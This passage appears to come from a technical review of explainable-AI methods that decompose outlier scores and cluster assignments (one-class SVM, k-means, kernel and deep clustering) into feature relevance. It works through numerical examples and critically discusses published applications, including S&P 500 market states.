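    R_i = sum over j of r_j * (x_i - u_ji)^2 / ||x - u_j||^2

output: o and R_1..R_d
```

If $x$ coincides with a support vector, the fraction in the last loop is 0/0. Since $r_j$ is also zero, the program can skip that term. A less obvious problem arises if the program computes $g(x)$ first and then takes its logarithm. At 40 bandwidths from the data, the kernel value is exp(−800), which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the score becomes infinite. Subtracting the smallest $h_j$ from every $h_j$ inside the exponentials and adding it back after taking the logarithm prevents this error.

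For the t-Student kernel, the score is the harmonic mean of the effective distances $h_j=(a+\|x-u_j\|^q)/\alpha_j$. Multiplying every $h_j$ by a common factor multiplies $o$ by the same factor, so the path to the root now shrinks all effective distances towards zero in proportion. The slopes are again constant on the path, and

$$R_j=\frac{1/h_j}{\sum_{j'}1/h_{j'}}\,o.$$

A fraction $\|x-u_j\|^q/(a+\|x-u_j\|^q)$ of each $R_j$ goes to the features, in the same proportions as before. The rest goes to no feature, and it is never zero because $a$ is positive.

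With $a=1$ and $q=2$, the point (2, 3) has an outlierness of 23.3. The shares are 0.417 and 0.583, the features receive 2.8 and 18.5, and 2.1 remains unassigned. The first feature gets 12% of the score, compared with 4% for the Gaussian kernel. The t-Student kernel decays more slowly with distance, so it preserves more of the influence of the more distant support vector, which is the only one that differs from the point in the first feature.

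### Images as collections of patches

One-class models with distance-based kernels work poorly in high dimensions, so Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon apply them to small patches of large images. The image's score is the sum of its patch scores, $O=\sum_t o_t$. Each patch's relevance is its own score, $R_t=o_t$, which the two steps described above divide among its pixels. Patches overlap, so a pixel's relevance is the sum of what it receives from every patch that contains it. If patches of 7 by 7 pixels start at every possible position, an interior pixel belongs to 49 patches and a corner pixel to only one, so geometry alone tends to make relevance lower near the border.

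In one experiment, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon trained a separate model on the patches of each image, so "anomalous" meant rare within that image. They added a circle, invisible to the human eye, to a picture of a grid. The heatmap showed the altered edges, but a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, missed them. Regular structures such as grid lines, wood grain and parking lines received little relevance. In another image, the heatmap highlighted a small defect but also some lamps, which are rare in the picture but not defective. These are four selected pictures, so they illustrate what the method can do but not how often it succeeds.

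The unassigned relevance is useful here. The authors chose a narrow kernel, with a bandwidth at the lower end of the distances between neighbouring patches. An ordinary patch close to a support vector then still has a score of about $-\log\alpha_j$, or 6.9 if there are 1,000 equal weights. Over tens of thousands of patches, these scores add up to a large part of $O$. They have no direction, so the pixels of ordinary patches stay dark. A rule that enforced conservation would have to spread these scores over tiny, meaningless differences.

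### Words that are missing from a comment

The same formula can give relevance to features that are absent from the input. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon took comments that up to ten annotators had checked for personal attacks, and trained a one-class SVM only on those that no annotator considered an attack. Each feature recorded whether a word stem occurred in the comment, and they kept common words such as "the".

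In a sarcastic comment insulting the recipient's spelling, the stems of "fantastic" and "idiot" received the most relevance among the words present. Among the absent words, "the", "to" and "and" ranked highest. The authors interpret such words as benign terms expected in a typical comment.

These scores follow from the formula. For features that are 0 or 1, $(x_i-u_{j,i})^2$ is 1 if the comment and support vector $j$ disagree on a word and 0 if they agree, so every disagreement with the same support vector counts equally. A word in the comment therefore receives relevance from all support vectors without it, and a missing word receives relevance from all those that contain it. Suppose "the" occurs in 80% of the support vectors and "fantastic" in 1%, and that all disagreements have similar weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving out "the" then scores 0.80, while using "fantastic" or an equally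 rare insult scores 0.99.

The model therefore cannot distinguish an insult from a rare compliment. The authors warn against concluding that it recognised the irony of "fantastic", which received relevance only because neutral comments seldom use it. The relevance of missing common words may also mostly reflect the comment's length, since a short, friendly comment would lack most of them too.

They add that a linear model could not provide this kind of information. That is true if the model's reference point is zero, because an absent word then contributes nothing. If the reference point is the average comment, a linear model would also assign scores to absent words.

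The authors set the kernel bandwidth σ to 10 in this experiment and describe this as a soft assumption that similar comments differ in ten terms. But the squared distance between two comments is the number of terms on which they differ, so a distance of 10 corresponds to 100 terms. Two comments that differ in ten terms have a similarity of 0.95. The kernel is therefore very wide for short comments, and the explanation comes close to comparing a comment with the average neutral comment.

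### Three layers for three kinds of detector

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* extends the procedure to detectors other than SVMs. It describes them with up to three layers, which extract features, compute distances and pool the distances. A single backward pass carries relevance through whichever of these layers a model has. This makes explanations comparable between models that otherwise have little in common.

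| Model | Features | Distance from | Pooling | Main approximation in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Raw input | Every training point | Soft minimum | Shares are constant and the undirected term is zero |
| Autoencoder | Raw input | The model's own reconstruction | None | The reconstruction is constant |
| Deep one-class network | Learned by a neural network | Origin of the feature space | None | The multiplier of each activation is constant |

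For kernel density estimation, the pooling step is the one derived above with all weights equal. The distance step uses a second-order Taylor expansion at the training point, where the first-order terms vanish, and gives the same squared differences. The scheme treats the undirected term in a new way, setting it to zero when modeling the relevance of each training point instead of withholding it from the features. The paper justifies this by the limit of an infinitely sharp minimum, in which one training point receives all the relevance. For a softer minimum, the error depends on how evenly the training points share the relevance.

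The paper also drops an additive constant from the density score, which changes the total to be distributed but not the ranking. In the two-point example, the score without the constant is −0.39, in units of squared distance, at the most typical point, (1, 0). A conserving method would therefore have to distribute a negative amount of outlierness there.

An autoencoder scores a point by its reconstruction error, $o(x)=\|x-r(x)\|^2$. If we treat the reconstruction $r(x)$ as a constant, feature $i$ receives relevance $(x_i-r_i(x))^2$. The explanation is then a map of the squared errors, which many users would plot even without an explanation method. But the reconstruction depends on the input, so treating it as a constant can assign relevance to the wrong features.

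An autoencoder that has learned that two features are normally equal might reconstruct both as their average. The point (1, 1) then has no error. If a fault changes the first feature to 3, the reconstruction becomes (2, 2) and each feature receives a relevance of 1, even though the second feature did not change. With (1, 1) as the reference point, Shapley values would assign the entire error of 2 to the first feature. The approximation assigns half of it to the second feature because the faulty value pulls that feature's reconstruction away from its correct value.

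The deep one-class network computes features $\phi(x)$ and scores the point by $\|\phi(x)\|^2$. For images of digits, the paper uses 640 features from a network trained to classify letters. For photographs of industrial products, it uses 4,096 features from VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The whitening transformation forms the final layer. The squared norm splits exactly into one term per output of that layer, but each term is the square of a sum, such as $(z_1+z_2)^2$, whose cross term $2z_1z_2$ depends on both inputs.

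The paper solves this by splitting the square into many thin pieces of the form $\max(0,\cdot)$, for which LRP rules already exist. Adding the pieces up gives the basic LRP rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the contributions $z_{jk}$. For contributions of 3 and −1, the squared output is 4 and the inputs receive 6 and −2. The remaining layers use the LRP-γ rule, with the usual assumption that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant factor. The factor does depend on the activation, but only through sums over many other neurons, which weakens the dependence. This argument is plausible for wide layers but weaker for narrow ones. The scheme also requires the model's centre to lie at the origin of the feature space. Otherwise the relevance would depend on differences from that centre instead of on the activations, and the standard rules would not apply.

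The scheme can also explain an average of the three detectors, which only adds another pooling layer. Before averaging, the paper standardises each detector's score to a mean of zero on the training data. The subtracted mean is another constant that cannot be attributed to any feature.

### Later versions of the procedure

*Unsupervised Detection and Explanation of Latent-class Contextual Anomalies* (2018) was an early application. It uses several one-class discriminants to explain points that are unusual only in relation to a hidden group in the data. It starts from support vector data description, which encloses the data in a sphere. With a Gaussian kernel, this model is equivalent to the one-class SVM, so the decomposition applies unchanged.

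The version that Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues published in 2024 restores conservation at the inputs. Their detector, D2Neighbors, pools squared distances to all training images, and the propagation rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{(x_i-u_{j,i})^2}{\epsilon+\|x-u_j\|^2}\,R_j.$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Apart from its effect, all of $R_j$ is distributed among the features. In the worked example, the features would receive 0.186 and 4.880, which add up to 5.066, but the second feature gets more than the 4.5 it contributes when measured from zero.

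The two rules can disagree about which feature matters more. With support vectors at (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and again with equal weights and σ = 1, the original rule gives the two features of the point (0, 0) relevance scores of 0.074 and 0.120, while the later rule gives them 0.175 and 0.120. This point is close to the data, with an outlierness of only 0.295. For distant outliers, the rules nearly agree because the undirected part is small by comparison.

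The assumption of constant shares is also harder to justify for D2Neighbors. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tune the soft minimum so that, on average, the relevance is spread over an effective number of images equal to a quarter of the training set, so the argument that one training point dominates no longer applies.

The same work also shows how to divide the score among spatial frequencies as well as pixels. An added layer transforms the image into frequency components and back, which leaves the prediction unchanged. An image with two pixels has only two components, their shared brightness and the contrast between them. If the two features in the worked example were pixels, the score of 5.066 would split into 2.81 for shared brightness and 2.25 for contrast. This helps when a detector reacts to fine noise across the whole image, which no single pixel would reveal. The journal version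 of this work is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, take the pooling rule back to supervised models. A two-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel compares the soft minimum of the distances to one class with that of the other. For support vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$ from opposite classes and with equal weights, each comparison is

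$$\|x-u_j\|^2-\|x-u_i\|^2=2(u_i-u_j)^\top\Bigl(x-\frac{u_i+u_j}{2}\Bigr).$$

The squares of $x$ cancel, so the network consists of linear units followed by a soft maximum and a soft minimum. Bley and colleagues also convert $k$-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign a point to the majority class among its $k$ nearest training points. With $k=9$, the decision depends only on whether the fifth-nearest neighbour from one class is closer than the fifth-nearest from the other. But their rule spreads the relevance evenly over the nine nearest neighbours in each class, so the explanation depends less on a single training point.

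Their main revision is an adjustable reference point, which a parameter η places anywhere between the origin (η = 0) and the midpoint of the two support vectors (η = 1). For any η, the method takes about as much computation as evaluating the classifier twice. Intermediate values did best in their accuracy tests. Such reference points are generally not root points, so conservation no longer holds.

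Suppose the two support vectors of the worked example belonged to different classes, with (2, 0) positive and (0, 0) negative. The converted classifier would then give the point (2, 3) an output of $4(x_1-1) = 4$. With η = 1, the first feature receives all 4 and the second receives nothing, although the second accounted for nearly all of the outlierness. The point is three units from both support vectors in the second feature, which makes it unusual but is not evidence for either class. With η = 0, the first feature would receive 8, twice the output.

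## Why a point belongs to its k-means cluster

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues score a point's membership in its k-means cluster as the squared distance to the nearest competing centroid minus the squared distance to the point's own centroid. A small network can compute this score using linear functions and a minimum.

### From centroids to a network

Let $c$ be the cluster whose membership we want to explain. For every competing cluster $k$, the squared distances differ by

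$$h_k=\|x-\mu_k\|^2-\|x-\mu_c\|^2.$$

Both squares contain $\|x\|^2$, which drops out when we expand them:

$$h_k=w_k^\top x+b_k,\qquad w_k=2(\mu_c-\mu_k),\qquad b_k=\|\mu_k\|^2-\|\mu_c\|^2.$$

These linear functions form the first layer of the network, with one neuron per competing cluster. The second layer returns the smallest of them, which is the membership score:

$$f_c(x)=\min_{k\neq c}h_k.$$

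If $f_c$ is positive, every $h_k$ is positive, so every competing centroid is further from $x$ than $\mu_c$ and k-means assigns $x$ to $c$. Conversely, if k-means assigns $x$ to $c$, every $h_k$ is positive and so is their minimum, $f_c$. The network makes the same decisions as k-means, and its weights come from the centroids, without training. Because the weights depend on $c$, a model with eight clusters needs eight networks, each with seven neurons in the first layer.

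If the clusters are equally common Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, $f_c/(2\sigma^2)$ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of cluster $c$ and that of its strongest competitor. With a variance of 1, a score of 8 means that cluster $c$ is $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as that competitor. The score differs from the distance to the edge of the cluster, which is the smallest value of $h_k/\|w_k\|$. The competitor with the smallest $h_k$ need not be the one that attains this value. The first version of the paper, from 2019, explained a soft log-odds score, which the revision of December 2021 replaced with $f_c$.

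### Sharing the score among the competing clusters

The backward pass starts by dividing $f_c$ among the neurons of the first layer:

$$R_k=\frac{\exp(-\beta h_k)}{\sum_{k'\neq c}\exp(-\beta h_{k'})}\,f_c.$$

This is a min-take-most rule, but unlike in the one-class SVM, the shares do not follow from the slopes of the score. K-means has a hard minimum, whose slope is 1 for the nearest competitor and 0 for all others. Only the backward pass softens this minimum, by an amount the user sets through the stiffness β. At β = 0 every competitor gets the same share, which agrees with the Shapley value of the minimum for a reference point of zero. As β grows, the nearest competitor's share approaches the full relevance.

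Suppose three clusters have centroids at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6), and the point (1, 1) belongs to the first. Its squared distances to the centroids are 2, 10 and 26, so $h$ is 8 for the second cluster and 24 for the third, and $f_c$ is 8. The second centroid differs from the first only in feature 1, and the third only in feature 2, so each competitor's relevance will go to a single feature.

With a hard minimum, feature 1 would receive all 8 and feature 2 nothing, and the same would hold at (1, 2.3). At (1, 2.4), the third centroid is the nearest competitor, so the scores would switch to 0 and 7.2. The membership score falls only from 8 to 7.2 over this small step, but the explanation would reverse completely. With β = 1/8, the feature scores go from 4.1 and 3.9 to 3.4 and 3.8 over the same step.

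The drawback of this continuity is that feature 2 receives a score of 0.95 at (1, 1), although changing it to any value below 2.33 would leave $f_c$ unchanged. Someone who wants to know what the model computes near this point can fairly object that the score should be zero. The argument for a non-zero score is that the point would leave the cluster if feature 2 rose above 3.

How soft should the rule be? In this example, β = 0 gives 4 to each feature, β = 1/24 gives 5.3 and 2.7, and β = 1/2 gives practically 8 and 0. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend

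$$\beta=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[f_c]},$$

the reciprocal of the average membership score in the data. A competitor whose $h_k$ exceeds the smallest one by an average score then gets 37% as much relevance as the nearest competitor, and one that exceeds it by three average scores gets 5%. This choice also makes the shares independent of the unit of measurement. Multiplying all features by 10 makes every $h_k$ a hundred times larger and β a hundred times smaller. The authors offer the formula as a simple heuristic, and in their tests it usually came close to the best value.

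The average has to use each point's score for its own cluster. Averaging over all points with $c$ fixed would include the negative scores of points outside $c$. For example, if the data consisted of one point at each of the three centroids, the scores for the first cluster would be 16, −16 and −36, which average −12. This would make β negative and give the largest share to the competitor with the largest $h_k$. The points' scores for their own clusters are 16, 16 and 36, which average 22.7.

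### Sharing each part among the features

The second step passes the relevance of each neuron on to the input features. It measures the point against the midpoint $m_k$ between the two centroids:

$$R_i=\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{(x_i-m_{ik})\,w_{ik}}{\sum_{i'}(x_{i'}-m_{i'k})\,w_{i'k}}\,R_k,\qquad m_k=\frac{\mu_c+\mu_k}{2}.$$

Kauffmann and colleagues call this the directional rule. The midpoint is equally far from both centroids, so $h_k$ is zero there, which makes it a root point. Multiplying out gives $w_k^\top m_k=\|\mu_c\|^2-\|\mu_k\|^2=-b_k$, and therefore

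$$\sum_i (x_i-m_{ik})\,w_{ik}=w_k^\top x+b_k=h_k.$$

The denominator in the rule is thus $h_k$, and the fractions for each competitor add up to 1. The features together receive the sum of all $R_k$, which is $f_c$, so relevance is conserved all the way to the inputs. Unlike the one-class SVM, k-means needs no unassigned remainder.

| Quantity for the point (1, 1), β = 1/8 | Competitor (4, 0) | Competitor (0, 6) | Total |
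|---|---|---|---|
| Weights $w_k$ | (−8, 0) | (0, −12) | |
| Constant $b_k$ | 16 | 36 | |
| Difference $h_k$ | 8 | 24 | |
| Share of $f_c$ | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1 |
| Relevance $R_k$ | 7.05 | 0.95 | 8 |
| Midpoint $m_k$ | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | |
| Passed to feature 1 | 7.05 | 0 | 7.05 |
| Passed to feature 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The numerator has a simpler form. Expanding it shows that

$$(x_i-m_{ik})\,w_{ik}=(x_i-\mu_{ik})^2-(x_i-\mu_{ic})^2,$$

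which is the part of $h_k$ that comes from feature $i$. A feature scores positively against a competitor if its value lies closer to the point's own centroid than to the competing one. For plain k-means, then, one can calculate the explanation from the centroids without building a network at all. With a hard minimum, only the differences from the nearest competitor remain. Kauffmann and colleagues use exactly these differences as a baseline, under the name nearest centroid analysis. With two clusters the baseline and the full method are identical. The network becomes useful when the clustering works on the output of another network, because the relevance can then continue backwards through that network's layers.

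Dividing by $h_k$ is safe inside the cluster, even though $h_k$ is zero on the boundary between two clusters. Inside the cluster, $f_c$ is positive and no $h_k$ is smaller than $f_c$, so the ratio $f_c/h_k$ never exceeds 1. Multiplying by this ratio can only shrink the difference from a distant competitor. In the example, the difference of 24 is multiplied by a share of 0.119 and a ratio of 1/3, so it contributes 0.95.

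This guarantee fails for clusters that the point is not in, so the method can safely explain $f_c$ only for the point's own cluster. For example, the point (−1, 1) belongs to the first cluster and has a negative score for the cluster at (4, 0). The point is equally far from (4, 0) and (0, 6), so the $h_k$ between those two clusters is zero, while the terms for the two features are −24 and 24. To explain the negative score, the rule would divide both terms by zero. To find out why the point is in the first cluster and not the second, it is better to explain the single difference $h_k$ between those two, which needs no division and gives 24 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2.

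Feature scores can also be negative for a point inside a cluster, and they can be larger than the total. The point (4, 4) belongs narrowly to the cluster at (4, 0), because its squared distance to that centroid is 16 and its squared distance to (0, 6) is 20. The membership score is only 4 because the scores of the two features, 13.8 and −9.8, largely cancel. Feature 1 matches the assigned centroid exactly, while the value of feature 2 is closer to 6 than to 0 and counts against the assignment.

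These signs depend on choosing the midpoint as the root point. Every point on the boundary between two clusters is a root point of $h_k$, so any of them could be used instead. Against the competitor (0, 6) alone, the midpoint gives the point (4, 4) scores of 16 and −12. The boundary point nearest to (4, 4) would give 1.2 and 2.8, both positive, because these scores follow the shortest way out of the cluster. The midpoint suits the question of why a point belongs to one cluster and not the other, because it compares the point with a typical case from each, feature by feature.

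### Market states in the S&P 500

In *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500*, Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022) used the method to measure which industrial sectors distinguish market states from one another. These states are eight recurring patterns that earlier researchers had found in the correlations between US stocks, and some correspond to periods of growth or crisis. The earlier researchers had compared the states only by looking at heatmaps of the centroids.

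They downloaded daily share prices from 1992 to 2012 and kept 249 companies that had belonged to the index for at least 99.5% of that time. The data covered 5,291 trading days. They added up the prices within each of ten sectors, which reduced the number of pairwise correlations from more than 30,000 to 45. They then standardised each sector's daily returns over the most recent 13 days and calculated the correlations between sectors over a sliding window of 40 trading days. Each data point was one day's set of 45 correlations.

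Wand and colleagues used eight clusters because three earlier studies had arrived at that number. Those studies had used a hierarchical form of k-means, which repeatedly splits the data in two. Wand and colleagues switched to ordinary k-means so that they could convert it into a network and explain its assignments. The switch changed the model moderately. The resulting sequence of states resembled the earlier ones, but many states also appeared briefly and in isolation outside their main period.

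The method produced 45 relevance scores for every trading day, so the authors needed a way to summarise each state. A few days with extreme scores distorted the mean, so they tried the median and also counted the days in each state on which each correlation had the highest score. When they sorted the correlations by this count, the curve usually stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose steeply. A statistical test for changes in slope placed the cutoff at the bend. The authors preferred the counts to the medians because the counts gave a clearer bend.

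A high score in this summary means that the correlation between two sectors differs between states, not necessarily that it is strong. If a correlation is 0.9 in every state, its weight $w_{ik}$ is zero and it receives no relevance. Looking for high or low values in a single centroid would therefore not have identified the relevant correlations.

Correlations with the energy sector stood out in states 1 and 6, and correlations with information technology (IT) dominated state 5. Utilities mattered in states 1 and 4, and telecommunications in states 3 and 4. For the last state, an earlier study had noted only that correlations were high throughout the market. Two of them stood out in the relevance scores. The first was between energy and finance. Wand and colleagues describe the second as IT with telecommunications in one passage and as IT with utilities in another. They conclude that a few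 correlations dominate each state, although more than ten of the 45 correlations remained after the cutoff in states 1 and 4.

To check whether the scores had found useful features, the researchers took the top correlation from each of the eight states and trained neural networks to predict the state from only these correlations. The networks reproduced 89.5% of the cluster assignments on average. Networks trained on eight correlations chosen by their medians reproduced 88.2%, and those trained on eight chosen at random from the remaining ones did noticeably worse. Each selection was tested with 100 networks, so chance in the training does not explain the gap.

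The 90% figure is less reliable than this ranking. Two consecutive 40-day windows share 39 days, so neighbouring data points are almost identical. If the split into training and test sets was random, nearly every test day had a close copy in the training data, which would inflate the results for all three selections. Random features are also a weak comparison. A stronger test would have used the eight correlations whose centroid values vary most between the states, which can be chosen without relevance scores.

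Wand and colleagues name energy and IT as the key sectors because each appears in three of the eight selected correlations. Utilities also appear in three, and the paper treats them as tied to energy because utility companies distribute gas and electricity. The eight correlations have sixteen places for sectors, an average of 1.6 per sector, so three is not many more than one would expect if no sector were dominant. The paper attributes the importance of IT to the dot-com bubble, and that of energy to its major influence on whether the economy is in crisis or growth. The claim about energy goes beyond the evidence, because relevance scores show which correlations separate the clusters, and a correlation can do that without either sector having caused the change of state.

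The method suits features that depend on each other, as correlations do, only to a limited extent. The paper argues that it suits them because it considers all features at once, and the values of other features do affect the shares and the ratio $f_c/h_k$. But the difference that the method credits to a feature depends only on that feature's own value and its two centroid values. Two correlations that always move together would therefore both receive full credit for the same information.

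They acknowledge that their data omit companies that went bankrupt or merged during the period, although what happened to those companies is informative about the economy. The sector labels are those of 2012 and do not reflect earlier reclassifications. Their correlation coefficient measures only linear relationships.

The explanation may also depend on the number of clusters. A later study of market states, *From sectorial coarse graining to extreme coarse graining* (2025), varied this number from 5 to 12 on data from 2006 to 2023. It reports that a collapse onto a single state persisted and only that state's label changed. This is reassuring about the clustering, but different sectors might still dominate the explanation, because each additional centroid is another alternative to compare with the assigned one.

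### Later uses

As more people asked for code, the developer jackmcrider proposed an implementation in *Neuralized K-Means* for Zennit, a Python library for LRP. A revision moved β from the converted model to the backward rule, so changing the explanation does not change the clustering.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) follows Kauffmann and colleagues in clustering the activations of an image network, with eight clusters per layer, but then uses its own measure to determine how clusters in an early and a late layer jointly contribute to a prediction. For a picture of a goldfish, the pairs of clusters with the highest joint relevance corresponded to distinct, meaningful parts of the image.

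*Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* divides 23,616 time steps from Dutch intensive-care records into six k-means clusters. The average level of AST, a liver enzyme, ranges from 51 to 349 units per litre across these clusters, but the standard deviation within the cluster with the highest average is 1,446. With so much spread, the averages do little to explain why a particular patient's record landed in a cluster. The study uses integrated gradients to examine how the clusters differ. For a single linear difference $h_k$, integrated gradients starting from the midpoint would give the same scores as the directional rule. In plain k-means, the two methods can therefore differ only in their reference point and in how they treat several competing clusters.

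*An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* reverses the order of the steps. It trains a classifier to distinguish cognitively normal people from patients with Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia, and computes relevance scores to explain the classifier's "normal" output. It then clusters people by these scores together with brain volumes and cortical thickness. The 81 selected features included 19 relevance scores. Clusters based on this combined set matched the diagnoses best, with a V-measure of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement.

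## Kernel clustering, deep clustering and algorithms with no formula to convert

K-means separates any two clusters with a flat boundary, so it cannot recover a ring around a core or two interlocking crescents. Kernel k-means can recover such shapes because it runs the same algorithm on the images $\Phi(x)$ in a feature space, where a flat boundary may correspond to a curved one in the original features. The difference between two squared distances is still linear in the coordinates of the feature space, but those coordinates mean nothing to a user. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore replace the feature-space distance with a score built from distances between the original points.

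### The distance to a whole cluster

Their construction assumes a Gaussian kernel. A set $C_c$ of support vectors $u_i$ represents cluster $c$. In this setting a support vector is any point that stands for part of the cluster, and it need not be a training point. The distance from $x$ to the cluster is

$$D_c(x)=-2\sigma^2\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{|C_c|}\sum_{i\in C_c}e^{-\|x-u_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

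This is a soft minimum, like the outlier score of the one-class SVM. A point is close to the cluster if it is close to any of its members, whatever the cluster's shape.

The exponential of $-D_c/2\sigma^2$ is the average similarity between $x$ and the members. If the centroid $\mu_c$ is the mean of the members' images, the feature-space distance therefore equals

$$\|\Phi(x)-\mu_c\|^2=1-2e^{-D_c(x)/2\sigma^2}+\|\mu_c\|^2.$$

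Within one cluster, the two distances rise and fall together. The last term, the average similarity among a cluster's members, matters when comparing clusters. It is near 1 for a compact cluster and smaller for a spread-out one. The two rules always give the same decisions only if this term is the same for every cluster, which means the clusters must be about equally heterogeneous.

Suppose one cluster has one support vector at 0, another has support vectors at 2 and 4, and σ = 1. The squared norms of the centroids are 1 and 0.57. The point 1.2 has an average similarity of 0.49 to the first cluster and 0.37 to the second, so the soft minimum assigns it to the first. Its squared distances to the centroids in feature space are 1.03 and 0.82, so kernel k-means assigns it to the second. The two rules give different assignments for all points between about 1.09 and 1.33.

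In the 2019 version of the paper, Kauffmann and colleagues added a constant to each cluster's distance so that the score reproduces the decisions of spherical kernel k-means, which scales all centroids to length 1. The 2021 version leaves the constant out. This omission does not affect its experiments, because the training procedure already assigns points by the soft minimum. The experiments do not show how well the score fits a standard kernel k-means model whose clusters differ in spread.

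### Comparing every pair of support vectors

To explain an assignment to cluster $c$, the method needs the differences $D_k-D_c$ for all competing clusters $k$. One could compute the distances first and subtract afterwards, as in a "naive" network that Kauffmann and colleagues considered in 2019. Its first layer consists of squared distances, however, and such neurons do not respond to a direction in input space. A difference between two soft minima can be rearranged so that the subtraction comes first. Each neuron in the first layer then compares one member $u_i$ of the assigned cluster with one member $u_j$ of a competitor:

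$$h_{ijk}=\|x-u_j\|^2-\|x-u_i\|^2.$$

This is linear in $x$, for the same reason as in plain k-means. The second layer takes a soft maximum over $i$ and the third a soft minimum over $j$, which gives $h_k=D_k-D_c$. The fourth layer takes the smallest $h_k$ as the membership score. Roughly, $x$ belongs to cluster $c$ if some member of $c$ is closer to $x$ than every member of every other cluster.

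The network can become large because its first layer needs a neuron for every pair of support vectors that joins the cluster being explained to another cluster. With eight clusters and ten support vectors in each, the network for one cluster has 7 × 10 × 10 = 700 neurons in its first layer. With 100 support vectors in each, it has 70,000, although the clustering model computes only 800 distances. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend about ten support vectors per cluster. A user with more can summarise them with a smaller set, or evaluate only the neurons that noticeably influence the result.

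The backward pass applies the min-take-most rule at the minima, its mirror image at the soft maximum and the directional rule in the first layer. The directional rule divides by a neuron's output, which is a problem when relevance reaches a neuron whose output is near zero. In the example above, the point 2 belongs to the second cluster with a score of 2.87. The neuron that compares the members at 2 and 0 has an output of 4 and receives 88% of the score. The neuron that compares the members at 4 and 0 receives the other 12%, but its output is zero because 2 is halfway between 0 and 4.

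Kauffmann and colleagues solve this by multiplying the relevance of each neuron by $h_{ijk}/h_k$ before passing it on, so the inactive neuron passes on nothing. They describe this as letting part of the relevance dissipate, but the ratio can also exceed 1. For the other neuron it is 4/2.87, so the input receives 3.52, more than the score being explained. For the point 0, which belongs to the first cluster, the input receives 4.03, less than the score of 5.38. The relevance scores from kernel k-means can therefore add up to more or less than the membership score.

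The same factor also makes the large network unnecessary. It cancels the denominator of the directional rule, and the shares of $i$ and $j$ turn out not to depend on each other. If $p_i$ is the share of $u_i$ in its own cluster's soft minimum and $q_j$ the share of $u_j$ in the competitor's, the score of feature $l$ becomes

$$R_l=\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{R_k}{h_k}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in C_k}q_j(x_l-u_{j,l})^2-\sum_{i\in C_c}p_i(x_l-u_{i,l})^2\Bigr).$$

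This requires one distance per support vector instead of one neuron per pair, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of support vectors. The limit of about ten applies to the network as Kauffmann and colleagues build it, but the explanation can be computed for much larger sets.

### Clusters in the features of a deep network

Deep k-means measures distances between the activations $a=\Psi(x)$ of a neural network. Since Ψ is already a network, the conversion only requires adding the linear layer and the minimum from plain k-means, with centroids in the space of activations. Ordinary LRP rules then propagate the relevance from the activations to the pixels. According to *Deep Sprite-based Image Models* (2026), the reliance on abstract features makes the results and failures of deep clustering hard to interpret, especially visually.

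Many deep clustering models output probabilities instead of distances. SCAN, a method for classifying images without labels, is one of them. Each cluster has a vector $\mu_k$, and the probability $p_k$ is proportional to $\exp(\mu_k^\top a)$. A user can now ask two different questions, and each leads to its own score. Why did cluster $c$ beat the next one? The answer is an explanation of

$$\log\frac{p_c}{\max_{k\neq c}p_k}=\min_{k\neq c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_k)^\top a.$$

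Why did the probability exceed a threshold θ? That calls for an explanation of

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}+\log\frac{1-\theta}{\theta},$$

which a network can compute with a soft minimum over all competitors in place of the hard one.

| Cluster probabilities | Score against the next cluster | Score against a threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.41 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
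| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.89 | 2.20 |

In the first row, the cluster has the highest probability but does not reach 50%, so its lead can be explained even though it does not cross the threshold. The threshold score is the same in the other two rows because it depends only on the competitors' combined probability. An analyst who wants to know why an image was assigned to "cats" and not "dogs" needs the first score, while the threshold score is right for a system that accepts only confident assignments.

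Kauffmann and colleagues found no equivalent neural network for models whose cluster probabilities follow a t-Student distribution, although these models approach ordinary k-means when the clusters lie far apart. The method also requires an available LRP rule. For SCAN, they replaced the published model's feature extractor, ResNet-18, with VGG-16, for which researchers had tested LRP rules extensively, and retrained the model. Its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 76.7% for the original. Neuralization needs no retraining in principle, but in this case the explanations apply to the retrained model rather than the published one.

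For time series, *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data* (2025) describes models with attention, which learn a weight for each time step or sensor. Getting these weights requires no separate explanation method, but according to the paper they indicate correlation, not causation.

### DBSCAN, hierarchical and spectral clustering

DBSCAN finds dense regions. A core point has at least a set number of points within a radius ε, and core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster. Points with no core point within ε count as noise. Hierarchical clustering merges the closest groups step by step. Spectral clustering links similar points in a graph, computes a few coordinates from the graph's eigenvectors and clusters the points in those coordinates. None of these methods compares points with centroids in a space that a simple formula could map back to the features.

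In 2019 Kauffmann and colleagues left DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering for future work. In 2021 they proposed explaining a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first, but did not test this. The surrogate would be the kernel k-means network, with parameters such as the weights of the data points adjusted until its boundaries match the given clustering. The same approach would cover clusters that experts have corrected by hand. Any classifier could imitate the assignments, including a decision tree, which *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) fits to arbitrary clusterings. But Kauffmann and colleagues argue that kernel k-means needs less adjustment because it also relies on distances between points. This should make the surrogate less likely to introduce a Clever Hans effect, a correct result based on irrelevant features, or to hide one that the original has.

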